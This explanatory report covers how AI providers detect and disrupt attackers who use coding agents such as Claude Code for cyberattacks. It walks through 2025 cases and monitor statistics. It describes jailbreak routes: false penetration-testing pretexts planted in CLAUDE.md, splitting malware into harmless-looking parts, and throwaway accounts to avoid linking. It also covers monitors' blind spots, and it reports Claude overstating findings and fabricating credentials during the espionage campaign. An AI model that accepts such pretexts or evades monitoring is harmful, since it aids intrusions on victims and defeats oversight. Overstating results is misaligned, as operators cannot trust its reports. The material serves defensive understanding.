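# How AI providers detect attackers who use their agents for cyberattacks

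## How an AI coding agent is turned to an attack, and what its provider can see

A coding agent is an AI language model that runs in a loop with software tools, so it can execute commands on a computer as well as write text. Programmers use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to find bugs, edit files and run tests. Since 2025, attackers have also used them to break into company and government networks. The agent program usually runs on the user's own machine, while the model runs on the servers of the provider, the company that operates it. Each step of an attack therefore passes through a third party's servers, and the provider can look for signs of misuse and cut the attacker off.

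This report covers attacks that people direct. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the intrusions, AI systems directly carried out or coordinated the work, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen material. Other incidents came to light in 2026, when agents that AI laboratories were testing broke into outside systems. No outside attacker directed those agents, and the laboratory was itself the user, so nobody had deceived the provider about who was asking. These incidents raise questions about how to contain a model under test, which this report does not cover.

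### The agent loop

Anthropic's developer documentation illustrates the loop with a routine repair. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The agent program sends this prompt to the model, along with standing instructions and a list of tools the model may call. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request to run the test command. The model cannot run anything itself, so the agent program runs the command on the user's machine and sends back the output, which shows three failures. That completes one turn. In the second turn, the model requests the contents of two files, and the program returns them. In the third, it requests an edit and another test run, and all three tests pass. The fourth reply is a sentence reporting the fix, with no tool call, so the loop ends.

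Codex works the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account, adds a detail that is important for detection. With each request, Codex resends the earlier messages, the model's tool calls and their results instead of relying on the server to remember them. Each new prompt therefore begins with an exact copy of the last one. The prompt grows until it approaches the context window, the limit on how much the model can take in at once. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter stand-in and continues. A single user instruction can set off hundreds of tool calls.

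Engineers call the program around the model a harness or a scaffold. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by Anthropic staff of accounts the company had banned, uses "scaffolding" for the code, architecture and tools that make a model more capable. The scaffold also includes stored notes that the model uses to continue a long task from one session to the next.

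Users can add their own tools to a scaffold, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools. A small program called an MCP server gives the model a tool's name, description and required inputs, and the model can then call it like any other tool. Bolin gives the example of a weather forecast tool. He notes that Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine, but the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which must enforce their own limits.

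For large jobs, an orchestrator, which may be a model or an ordinary program, divides the work among subagents, giving each one a single task. Each subagent is a separate instance of the model. In Claude Code, a subagent normally starts with an empty context window and returns only a summary when it finishes, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Developers want this because it keeps the main conversation short. But a subagent may then receive only its own part of the job, and if the orchestrator is an ordinary program, no model has to receive the whole plan.

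An attacker can use all of this without modifying it. The loop that runs a test suite can also run a network scanner, and an MCP server can provide a password-guessing tool. Guru and colleagues report that GTG-1002, the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025, attached open-source security-testing tools to Claude Code as MCP servers. Building such a scaffold once took some skill, but by September 2026 Anthropic was warning that anyone can download frameworks that reproduce much of it.

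### Dual use, and why a pretext works

Providers train their models to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords. A jailbreak is any input that gets a model to do something this training should make it refuse. Some jailbreaks exploit technical quirks, but in security work a believable story can be enough.

Companies pay professionals to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, a service called penetration testing. The tester scans for exposed machines, gets in by an unexpected route, gains greater privileges, and moves from one machine to the next. A thief takes the same steps in the same order with much the same tools. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which may come from someone who means to repair the code or from someone who means to exploit it. Anthropic, in an account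 of the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model, calls all security capabilities dual use to some degree. It says that for the riskiest of the activities that professionals carry out every day, legitimate and harmful uses differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation.

A model cannot tell from the commands alone who is asking for them or why, so it relies mainly on what the user writes. A pretext is a false account of both, most simply a claim to be testing a client's security with the client's permission. It does not have to overpower the model's safety training, because helping would be right if the claim were true, and for many paying customers it is. If the model disbelieved everyone, it would be useless to these testers, but if it believed everyone, any attacker could get its help by lying.

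An attacker can also rely less on the story by splitting the harmful task into steps that each look harmless, which is called decomposition. The two methods work well together, and both work well with an orchestrator, which splits tasks anyway.

Providers can respond in two broad ways, by refusing more requests or by asking for better evidence about the user. Anthropic took the first approach with Fable 5. It widened what it calls the safety margin, a band of probably innocent requests that its filters block as a precaution, and accepted that this would block more harmless work. OpenAI's Trusted Access scheme takes the second approach by tying access to identity and trust. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program does too, by letting verified security professionals work with fewer interruptions, and as of October 6, 2026, Anthropic offers three tiers of such access. Verification gives the provider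 evidence about the person instead of only a claim. It provides much less evidence about whether the owner of a particular target agreed to a particular test, and it fails if someone else gets hold of the verified account.

### What passes through the provider's servers

Because the agent needs a new decision from the model after every step, the provider receives something close to a running transcript of the intrusion. The transcript includes the user's instructions, the model's replies and the exact text of each tool call. It also includes the results the model needs to choose the next step, such as lists of machines on the victim's network, error messages and the contents of files the agent opened. The provider also receives the list of tools available to the agent, and a list made up of scanners and password crackers is informative even before the user gives any instructions.

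The prompts and replies are the main evidence, but the provider has other records too. It knows when each request arrived, and a series of requests faster than a person could type suggests automation. It has an account and usually a means of payment, though either may be stolen. An archived version of Anthropic's privacy policy lists investigating fraud and abuse among the purposes for which the company may use personal data. According to *Data usage*, a page of Anthropic's product documentation, the routine performance data that Claude Code reports, such as response times and usage patterns, contains no code or file paths.

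Much of an attack never enters this traffic. The attacker's plan may exist only in a chat between accomplices or in the orchestrator's logic. Data the scaffold stores outside the model, such as a database of stolen passwords or a queue of targets, reaches the provider only when some of it goes into a prompt. If the attacker copies a command out of the conversation and runs it by hand, the provider does not learn the result. If the attacker splits the job between two providers' models, each provider sees only its own part. The traffic also doesn't show whether the target consented, so a provider can know exactly what an agent did to a hospital's server without knowing whether the hospital had hired the person directing the agent.

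How much a provider can work out also depends on what data it keeps. Because the agent resends its history with each request, a monitor (any separate system that reads an agent's traffic and scores it for misuse) can assess much of a conversation from the latest request, even if the provider stores nothing afterwards. To compare that conversation with last week's, or with one on another account, the provider needs a record. Anthropic keeps business customers' Claude Code data for 30 days by default. For organisations that have arranged zero data retention, it generally does not store prompts and replies, but it does keep the verdicts of its safety classifiers, the trained models that label traffic as allowed or not.

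Anthropic decided that verdicts alone were not enough for its most capable models. Since June 9, 2026, its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required customers who use Mythos-class models to accept 30-day retention of their conversations on every platform that offers these models. Anthropic says this is because some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one gets through, and a state espionage campaign may become apparent only when classifiers can examine a long stretch of traffic at once. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled path, for instance after an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

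When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the retained data stays in the cloud company's environment. Anthropic's *API and data retention* names the cloud company, rather than Anthropic, as the processor of that data. The people who know most about how attackers misuse Claude may therefore have less direct access to the record than the cloud company has.

### From a flag to an investigation

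A suspicious score is only a lead, which a threat intelligence team then investigates. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's team does this, starting with detection. Leads come from automated tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Anthropic (2025) called this work a safety net for harms that its standard detection had missed, and described software that summarises large volumes of conversations so that investigators can search them for patterns.

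Investigators then review the activity to establish what the user was doing and how. This takes time, and the first signal may not be enough to tell. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 but established what it was only through later investigation, according to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025).

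The next stage is attribution, which means naming who is responsible, and the team attempts it only where the evidence allows. A GTG (Generative Threat Group) number lets Anthropic track an actor whose identity it may not know. Attribution has become harder. Investigators used to treat technical skill as a hint that a state was involved, but Anthropic says in its September 2026 report that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal, because a lone operator with an agent can now sustain a campaign that once needed a skilled team.

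Anthropic uses "disrupt" to mean banning the accounts. A ban stops the attacker from using Claude through those accounts, but it does not remove the attacker from a network already entered or prevent a new account or a move to another model. In the last of the five working stages, "strengthen", the team uses what it learned to improve classifiers, policies and product safeguards. Guru and colleagues report that after their study of banned accounts, the company widened both its classifiers and its probes, which are small classifiers that run on a model's internal activations instead of its text. The company also lists a sixth activity, sharing findings with governments, partners and the public, which is the source of most of what outsiders know about these attacks.

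That public record is skewed because it consists largely of providers' own accounts of attackers they caught. Anthropic also says that it publishes its most notable and novel cases, which are not typical misuse. Such reports are evidence that detection sometimes works, but they cannot be used to estimate how often, because they leave out the attackers who escaped notice.

### Recall, false positives and rare events

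Two numbers describe how well a monitor performs: recall, the share of real misuse it catches, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless use it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold for raising a flag catches more attackers but also flags more innocent customers. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that a provider can stop or examine only a small part of its legitimate traffic. The useful measure is therefore a monitor's recall at a false-positive rate the provider can accept.

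Neither number tells an investigator how likely it is that a given flag is real. That depends as well on how common misuse is. If *p* is the share of all sessions that are malicious, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{share of flags that are real} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

The top line counts malicious sessions that the monitor flags, and the bottom line counts all flagged sessions, malicious and harmless together.

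The formula implies that even a good monitor can produce mostly false flags. Suppose a provider handles a million sessions, ten of them malicious, and its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The monitor catches nine of the ten attackers, but it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless sessions. Fewer than one flag in a thousand is real, and at ten minutes a flag, investigators would need nearly 1,700 hours to review them all. Perfect recall would catch only one more attacker and leave the false flags in place. Cutting the false-positive rate to one in 100,000 would leave about ten false flags beside the nine real ones, provided that the stricter threshold did not also let more attackers through.

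Pramod and colleagues note that misuse is rare in the real world but common in a benchmark built to study it. One part of their benchmark pairs 582 harmful exchanges with 583 harmless ones, and they report recall at a false-positive rate below 10%. If a monitor had 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, about nine in ten of its flags would be correct on a set split this evenly. Among the million hypothetical sessions, about one in 11,000 of its flags would be correct.

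One remedy is to pass every flagged session to a second monitor. If it had the same 90% recall and 1% false-positive rate as the monitor in the example, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first monitor's, about eight attackers and a hundred innocent sessions would remain, few enough for a small team to read in a few days. But the mistakes are probably related, because the harmless sessions that look most like attacks are genuine penetration tests, and they will look like attacks to both monitors.

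## Attackers who directed the model by hand in 2025

Penetration tests resemble attacks, and in 2025 one criminal exploited this by claiming to be a tester. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes the criminal, whom the company tracks as GTG-2002. This person used Claude Code to break into organisations, copy their records and threaten to publish them unless the victims paid. Anthropic calls the practice "vibe hacking", after "vibe coding", in which a programmer describes a program in everyday language and a model writes it.

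In the more modest cases that OpenAI published the same year, users asked ChatGPT for pieces of malicious software (malware) and then used them elsewhere. A person stayed closely involved in these cases from both companies, whereas GTG-1002, the espionage group that Anthropic caught that September, handed more of the work to the model.

### One extortionist and Claude Code

Before requesting any work, the operator put standing instructions in CLAUDE.md, a file that Claude Code reads automatically. Programmers normally use this file to record how they like a project built and tested. The operator's version listed preferred attack methods and rules for ranking targets, along with the pretext that the operator tested network security under official support contracts. Because the file supplied context for every interaction, the model received this claim with each new task.

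Anthropic illustrates the case with documents that its staff wrote to imitate the originals. In an imitation of a session summary, the operator supplies the details needed to enter a company's network, switches off the agent's requests for confirmation, and orders it to move on to the next victim when finished. A second imitation includes requests from the middle of an intrusion, such as repairing broken tools and finding the victim's financial systems. The imitations may not reproduce the operator's exact words, but they indicate that Anthropic believed the operator chose the purpose, provided the way into at least some networks, and kept telling the agent what to look for.

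Claude Code did much of the technical work:

- **Finding targets.** It scanned thousands of VPN gateways, the entry points through which staff connect to a company network from outside, and sorted the vulnerable ones by country and technology.
- **Getting in and moving around.** During live intrusions it located the machines that control logins and hold databases, extracted sets of passwords, and advised on gaining greater privileges.
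- **Avoiding antivirus software.** It disguised existing tools and wrote new ones. When a disguise failed, it supplied another.
- **Stealing and sorting data.** From victims including a defence contractor, healthcare providers and a financial institution, it extracted social security numbers, bank details, patient records and export-controlled documents.
- **Preparing the extortion.** It analysed the stolen financial records to decide how much to demand, then wrote ransom notes that quoted the victim's own figures and the regulations of its industry.

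This operator threatened to expose victims' stolen files instead of encrypting them and selling the key, as ransomware gangs traditionally do. The ransom notes appeared on victims' screens when their machines started up and set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. Claude also drew up plans, called "profit plans" in the documents, that listed other ways to make money from the same theft, such as selling the data or blackmailing the individuals named in it.

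Anthropic's report describes the operation as "potentially affecting" 17 or more organisations within about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Anthropic's announcement of the findings calls them targets, so 17 is not a count of confirmed thefts. One passage of the report gives the ransom demands as $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, while another puts some above $500,000. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid.

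It also doesn't settle how much the agent did on its own initiative. Anthropic calls the standing instructions only a guide, and says that Claude Code decided how to enter networks, which data to take and how to word the demands. But its description of the live intrusions refers to "real-time assistance" and guidance, which suggests that the agent was answering requests. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, went further, telling The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. The imitation summaries include corrections and mid-course requests, so they fit the description of an agent answering requests better. Anthropic's main conclusion, that one person could do the work of a team, holds either way, because an agent that only runs commands on request still replaces several specialists.

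### How Anthropic found the operator, and what it built afterwards

Anthropic's chapter on GTG-2002 does not say how the company noticed the operator. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic says it found a different attacker, "like with the first case", through ad hoc threat hunting, in which analysts search for misuse instead of waiting for an alert. GTG-2002 is the first case in the report, so Anthropic apparently found it the same way. If so, the company's automated safeguards did not produce the lead that ended the operation. Anthropic does not say what its analysts noticed.

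The traffic contained plenty of evidence of an attack. Scanning networks and testing passwords fit the pretext, but an honest tester doesn't need a ransom note demanding Bitcoin. One tester would also be unlikely to hold support contracts with so many unrelated organisations and attack them all within a month. However, this evidence builds up late. A monitor could recognise the ransom note with few false alarms, but by then the operator already had the data. At a pace of seventeen organisations a month, each week of delay would expose about four more.

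Anthropic banned the accounts and began developing a classifier for this type of activity. It also began work on another detection method, intended to bring similar behaviour within its standard enforcement process. Anthropic's announcement of the same findings says that the company had already developed the classifier and introduced the other method. Neither source explains which behaviour the classifier is meant to detect, or gives its recall or false-positive rate. Outsiders can therefore conclude that Anthropic turned a chance discovery into a routine check, but they can't tell how well the check works.

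Anthropic's analysts were also hunting for misuse when they found the other attacker, a Chinese speaker who had used Claude throughout a nine-month campaign against critical infrastructure in Vietnam. The attacker appears to have broken into major telecommunications companies and government databases. They used Claude for 12 of the 14 categories of attacker behaviour in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that security teams commonly use. Anthropic does not say how far into the campaign its analysts spotted the activity. It says it has since put new detection systems into operation, but again publishes no measure of their performance.

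### Malware requested one piece at a time

OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking developer who was writing Windows malware and distributing it inside a fake copy of a popular tool for video-game players. Unlike GTG-2002, which left a provider a long record to examine, this developer tried to leave as short a record as possible. The developer signed up to ChatGPT with a temporary email address, held one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned the account and opened another.

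The requests were mostly small programming jobs. In one, the developer asked for help with a faulty web connection. Others were about changing the settings of Windows' built-in antivirus program, or fixing the code that messaged the developer whenever the malware infected a new victim. Several could, on their own, have come from an ordinary programmer or system administrator.

OpenAI credits the discovery to its "scaled cyber abuse detection process" but doesn't explain how that process works or how it linked the accounts. It must have linked them, since it describes them as a cluster apparently run by one actor. The developer's precautions may have made the accounts easier to detect. A new account with a throwaway address, one technical conversation and no return visit forms a recognisable pattern, although many harmless visitors also try a service once and leave. The developer probably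 also had to paste parts of the same program into successive accounts, which would have given OpenAI matching text to find.

OpenAI banned the accounts and worked with the company hosting the fake game aid to take it down. OpenAI believed it had caught the operation early. Samples of the malware had appeared on VirusTotal, a service that checks uploaded files with many antivirus programs, but OpenAI found no evidence that the malware had spread widely.

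OpenAI's October 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes a Russian-speaking operator who used a small number of ChatGPT accounts and kept returning to the same code. ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious programs, including one that records a victim's keystrokes. The operator then asked for components: code to run a program from memory, read passwords stored in a browser, watch the clipboard or upload files through a messaging service.

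OpenAI says this code became malicious only if someone used it that way outside ChatGPT. The refusals kept the model from producing finished malware, but did much less to stop someone who knew how to join the parts. This operator apparently knew how, since many of the prompts required detailed knowledge of Windows. A beginner would have had to ask how the parts fitted together, which would have revealed more of the plan. Experiments described later in the report measure how often monitors miss tasks split up in this way.

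OpenAI judged that repeated work on the same code pointed to continuing development rather than occasional testing. It says it linked the accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because it saw the users posting proof of their activities in a Telegram channel for those groups. It does not say whether the posts led it to the accounts or whether it found the posts while investigating accounts it already suspected.

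Without knowing how OpenAI's investigation began, it is hard to judge its monitors from this case. If it began with a flag on the accounts, the case is evidence that OpenAI's software can at least sometimes recognise a harmful project from the requests alone. If it began with the Telegram channel, the case is evidence of good intelligence work but shows little about the software.

### Evidence from outside the conversation

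OpenAI places many such requests, like translating a text or modifying some code, in a "gray zone", where the same words could come from a harmless user or a criminal. The company says it therefore looks for patterns in an actor's behaviour instead of judging single exchanges. When a pattern is ambiguous, information from outside the platform can make the case much stronger.

In one example from the October report, a group of Chinese-speaking users wanted ChatGPT's help with debugging code and writing phishing emails, which try to trick recipients into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. The drafts were polite notes that claimed to come from academics or conference organisers, and the group's targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American think tanks. A single draft might have passed for normal correspondence, but someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from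 the email address used to register at least one of the ChatGPT accounts. The users' code also shared details with malware that two security companies, Proofpoint and Volexity, had already described. OpenAI does not say which of these links it found first.

OpenAI had weaker evidence about a group of Korean-speaking users. Their activity overlapped with a report by the security company Trellix on phishing against South Korean diplomatic missions. Their language, working hours and subjects all fitted what security researchers know of North Korean groups, but OpenAI declined to name a culprit. It found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in Trellix's report. Many of the accounts were active during the same narrow periods, and each seemed to handle a single type of job. The accounts could have belonged to a team with divided duties or to one person keeping tasks apart, and OpenAI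 does not choose between these explanations.

An outside indicator can identify an attacker's account before it has sent any prompts. On October 22, 2024, a North Korean group opened four Claude accounts. The group runs Contagious Interview, a campaign that uses fake job offers to get malware onto software developers' machines. It was using internet addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already published. Anthropic's automated system banned two of the accounts immediately, before they had sent a prompt, and the group abandoned the other two without using them.

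The ban kept the group off those accounts, but the campaign continued and later had more than 140 victims, according to outside research that Anthropic cites. Published indicators work best against careless attackers who return. A new attacker has no known addresses, and an experienced group can replace the ones that investigators have published.

Providers can detect more misuse by sharing what they find. Anthropic used public reports to locate many accounts belonging to fraudulent North Korean job applicants, then found more through private exchanges with other organisations. It later improved its tools for comparing such information with activity on its own platform. OpenAI says that an Anthropic report on a political influence campaign enabled it to connect the campaign to an actor whose accounts OpenAI had shut down the year before. Making this connection did not require either company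 to see the other's private conversations.

Outside evidence sometimes confirms a suspicion that a provider already had. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking malware developer with Clio, its automated, privacy-preserving tool for analysing Claude usage. Within two hours of Claude generating the code, samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, submitted from Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Anthropic took this as a sign that the developer might already be using the malware against victims. Anthropic also connected a Claude account to a British ransomware seller who had advertised on criminal forums since at least January 2025, but did not say whether it found the account or the advertisements first.

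### Old methods and a new kind of labour

OpenAI and Anthropic drew different lessons from their 2025 cases. In August, Anthropic said that criminals were using AI to carry out sophisticated attacks as well as to get advice on them. In October, OpenAI said that the attackers it had banned were adding AI to their existing methods. It found no new tactics in its cyber cases, and no evidence that its models had given anyone a new offensive capability. The Chinese-speaking group, for example, mainly gained speed and better language.

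These judgements are compatible. OpenAI assessed whether the techniques were new, and most of GTG-2002's were not. Criminals had long been exploiting weak VPN gateways, stealing passwords and blackmailing victims with their own data. Anthropic described who did the work. GTG-2002 could direct an agent through familiar tasks that would once have required several skilled people.

The companies were also looking at different products. OpenAI's published cases involved ChatGPT accounts, and in the Russian-speaking operator's case OpenAI says its models did not run any of the attacker's tools. Anthropic could watch Claude Code work inside victims' networks. Anthropic's August report also includes attackers similar to those OpenAI described, such as the Chinese-speaking attacker in the Vietnam case, who used Claude as an adviser and programmer. Much of the contrast comes from one case in which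 a criminal chose to use an agent, so the reports don't show that criminals used Claude for serious attacks and ChatGPT for minor ones.

That choice affects how much a provider can learn. OpenAI said it could not verify what the Russian-speaking operator did outside ChatGPT, whereas Claude Code's traffic included evidence about GTG-2002's victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) observed that people who used ChatGPT at every stage of fraudulent job applications had "increased their exposure" by doing so. GTG-2002 was even more exposed but still reached at least 17 organisations, so having the evidence did not ensure that Anthropic would act on it in time.

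OpenAI's later publications add little to the comparison. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the company's February report, covers scams, influence campaigns and an attempt to gather information about Americans and write them deceptive emails. It repeats that attackers usually combine AI with older tools, and adds that they may use several models at different stages. It contains no case of an attacker running an intrusion through an agent.

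OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which appeared in June, covers influence operations. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes a Cambodian scam network that the company exposed in August, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a pro-Russian publicity campaign it exposed the same month. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 30, concerns people who tried to extract a model's hidden reasoning, which could help them copy its abilities. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* covers more influence operations, from October.

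Such reports are selective, so they don't show that attackers avoided OpenAI's agents. OpenAI found that criminals were adding AI to old methods, but that finding rests on cases from 2025, before its models became much more capable. These later reports neither confirm nor overturn it for intrusions. By contrast, AI systems ran most of the intrusions in Anthropic's September 2026 report.

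## The espionage campaign run through Claude Code in September 2025

In mid-September 2025, a few weeks after publishing the GTG-2002 case, Anthropic caught a group it calls GTG-1002 using Claude Code to break into organisations. The company has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group attacked about 30 organisations in several countries, including major technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins but did not name the victims.

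Unlike GTG-2002, which had directed Claude Code through each intrusion, GTG-1002's operators built a framework that directed it for them. They approved the next move at certain points. Anthropic published its account on November 13, 2025. A month later Logan Graham, who leads the company's research on the dangerous capabilities of AI models, testified about the case to Congress under oath. His testimony, in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), includes some details missing from the company's report.

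### How the attackers divided the work

People had to build the framework before Claude could do anything. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called this the hardest part of the system. An operator could then enter a target and click a button, and the framework would assign jobs to instances of Claude. These instances worked through MCP servers connected to a web browser, code-analysis software and open-source security tools. According to Anthropic, the group's custom work went into connecting these components.

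The operators also needed a pretext, so they claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be testing their clients' defences. According to Anthropic's announcement, they instead told Claude that it was an employee of such a firm. Graham's written statement says they lied about this "in some instances", so they may not have needed the story for every task.

The framework broke each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses, testing a password or extracting data, and a separate subagent did each one. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the attackers had also set up a network of many accounts and used separate instances of the model for parts of the attacks on different targets. They routed the traffic through a private network that hid where it came from.

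Anthropic's report leaves it unclear who or what divided the attack into tasks. One passage says the framework used Claude as the orchestrator, breaking attacks into tasks for the subagents. The next paragraph describes Claude as an "execution engine" inside a larger automated system, whose own logic tracked the attack and moved it from phase to phase. If Claude divided the attack, Anthropic's servers must have received something close to the whole plan, but if ordinary code did, they may have received only the pieces.

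### Six phases and the points of approval

Anthropic divides the operation into six phases:

| Phase | What Claude did | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing a target | Very little | Entered the target and supplied the pretext |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped the networks and services of several targets at once | Reviewed the findings |
| 3. Finding a way in | Looked for vulnerabilities, wrote code to exploit them and tested it | Approved the move to active exploitation |
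| 4. Moving through the network | Collected passwords and other credentials, and worked out which systems they opened | Reviewed the credentials and authorised their use |
| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Decided what to take and keep |
| 6. Documentation | Kept a written record of the attack throughout | No part that Anthropic describes |

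In two examples from Anthropic's report, operators spent only minutes reviewing Claude's work. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a vulnerability, writing an exploit and, after an operator approved it, using the exploit to break in. The operator's review took two to ten minutes. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours in a victim's database. It logged in with stolen credentials, found the most powerful accounts, created a hidden account for later access and sorted the data it had copied. An operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

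The written record from the sixth phase let the operators resume an attack after a break, or hand it to a colleague, without having to work out what Claude had done. Anthropic also found evidence that the group passed its access to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted. Banning the accounts may not have affected those teams.

Anthropic estimated in its announcement that people intervened at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, took this to mean four to six interventions in the entire operation. But Anthropic's report also uses "campaign" for the attack on a single target, which seems the more likely meaning here. Full attacks on all 30 targets would then have required 120 to 180 decisions. The real number was probably lower, since most of the attacks failed, but the operators would still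 have made decisions regularly.

### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

Anthropic's best-known claim about the campaign is that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but the company has been inconsistent about what the figure measures. Its report applies the figure to "tactical operations" and puts the human share at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". Its announcement says AI performed 80 to 90 percent of the campaign. Graham's written statement applies the figure to the campaign's tasks, while his spoken testimony applies it to work that had previously required people.

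These percentages could differ widely. If an agent runs 999 scans and a person then makes the single decision to break in, the agent has performed 99.9 percent of the tasks, but that does not make its contribution 999 times as important as the person's.

The company inferred Claude's share of the work from how fast the group worked, how many requests it sent and the patterns in its activity. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second, which no person could do by typing. This speed is good evidence that software sent the requests, but it doesn't show who was making the decisions. A programmer running several subagents at once can also produce requests faster than anyone could type.

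Anthropic also observed that Claude received far more data than it produced as text, and took this as confirmation that Claude was analysing stolen information instead of writing explanations for a person to read. The inference is reasonable, but the ratio alone is weak evidence. An agent resends the history with each request, so input can greatly exceed output even in a routine software repair. Anthropic does not publish the ratio or explain whether it counted the resent history.

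Anthropic also does not show how it turned these observations into a percentage. The two timed examples are broadly consistent with the claim, since the operator's time comes to between about 1 and 14 percent of the total. Graham also gave a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. One operator among eleven people would be 9 percent of the team, which is also close to Anthropic's range. However, this estimate may be the same judgement in another form rather than an independent check.

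The figure probably excludes the work of building the framework, since Graham described the human share as reviewing Claude's output and directing the models. It is also a poor measure of how much Claude improved on older automation. A conventional scanning program can check thousands of machines after a person enters one command, so it also does nearly all the work if tasks are counted. To measure Claude's contribution, Anthropic would have to compare the operation with one that used the same tools but ordinary scripts in place of Claude.

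Klein called the case the most autonomous misuse his team had seen. He told CyberScoop that as recently as March 2025, attackers had been copying and pasting from chatbot conversations. But he also said the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic", because it still needed a human operator. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called it "AI-assisted, partially autonomous". That fits Klein's description better than the claim in Anthropic's report that the attack was "largely executed without human intervention at scale".

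Anthropic's announcement originally said that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. On November 14, the day after publication, Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The original wording had overstated the speed perhaps a thousandfold, but the corrected rate still supports the conclusion that software was sending the requests.

In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, a commentary on the December hearing, Lee repeated the original figure after it had been corrected, as part of an argument that attacks now move too fast for existing defences. Lee also described the targets as American, whereas Graham's statement refers to foreign governments and global companies. CyberScoop's article opened by saying that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, although Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and only a handful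 of breaches.

### Claude's false claims of success

Anthropic reports that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude reported obtaining credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Graham added that it sometimes reported success when it had failed.

The operators therefore had to check everything Claude claimed to have found, which used up some of the time it saved them. They could not safely pass unchecked results from one phase to the next, because an invented password from the fourth phase would waste effort in the fifth and cause a failed login that the victim's security staff might notice. The approval points thus let the attackers check Claude's work as well as control the operation. Klein said that after Claude listed a target's systems, it did not start testing them until a person had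 reviewed the list.

*An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) suggests that these errors might help to explain why so few of the attacks succeeded. But many of the targets may have had good defences, and Anthropic may have banned some accounts before the attackers could finish. Anthropic does not say why individual attacks failed, so readers cannot tell how much the errors contributed. It calls the errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but that judgement is about the models of 2025 and may not hold for later ones.

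False claims also complicate a provider's investigation. Investigators can't treat Claude's claim to have stolen a password as proof that it did. They have to check what the victim's systems returned, or ask the victim. This may be one reason Anthropic distinguishes the roughly 30 targets from the handful of intrusions its investigation confirmed.

### How Anthropic detected the campaign

Anthropic's report says only that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". It does not say what the signal was, how long the attack had been running, or how many accounts the group used.

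Graham answered some of these questions in testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security. He said Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm. The company had several systems for detecting suspicious use, he said, including classifiers for cyberattacks and YARA rules, which are patterns that security teams use to recognise malicious files. One of these systems flagged the activity, and people began investigating immediately. Graham did not say which system, and he gave the number of accounts only as "many".

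An automated system therefore detected this campaign first, whereas Anthropic's analysts had apparently found GTG-2002 through ad hoc threat hunting. The report's reference to the "sustained nature" of the attack suggests that evidence built up over many requests before the system flagged it. A YARA rule could have matched a single request, so a system that tracks activity over time seems more likely. But there is very little evidence for this inference. Anthropic has not said how many harmless accounts the same system flagged.

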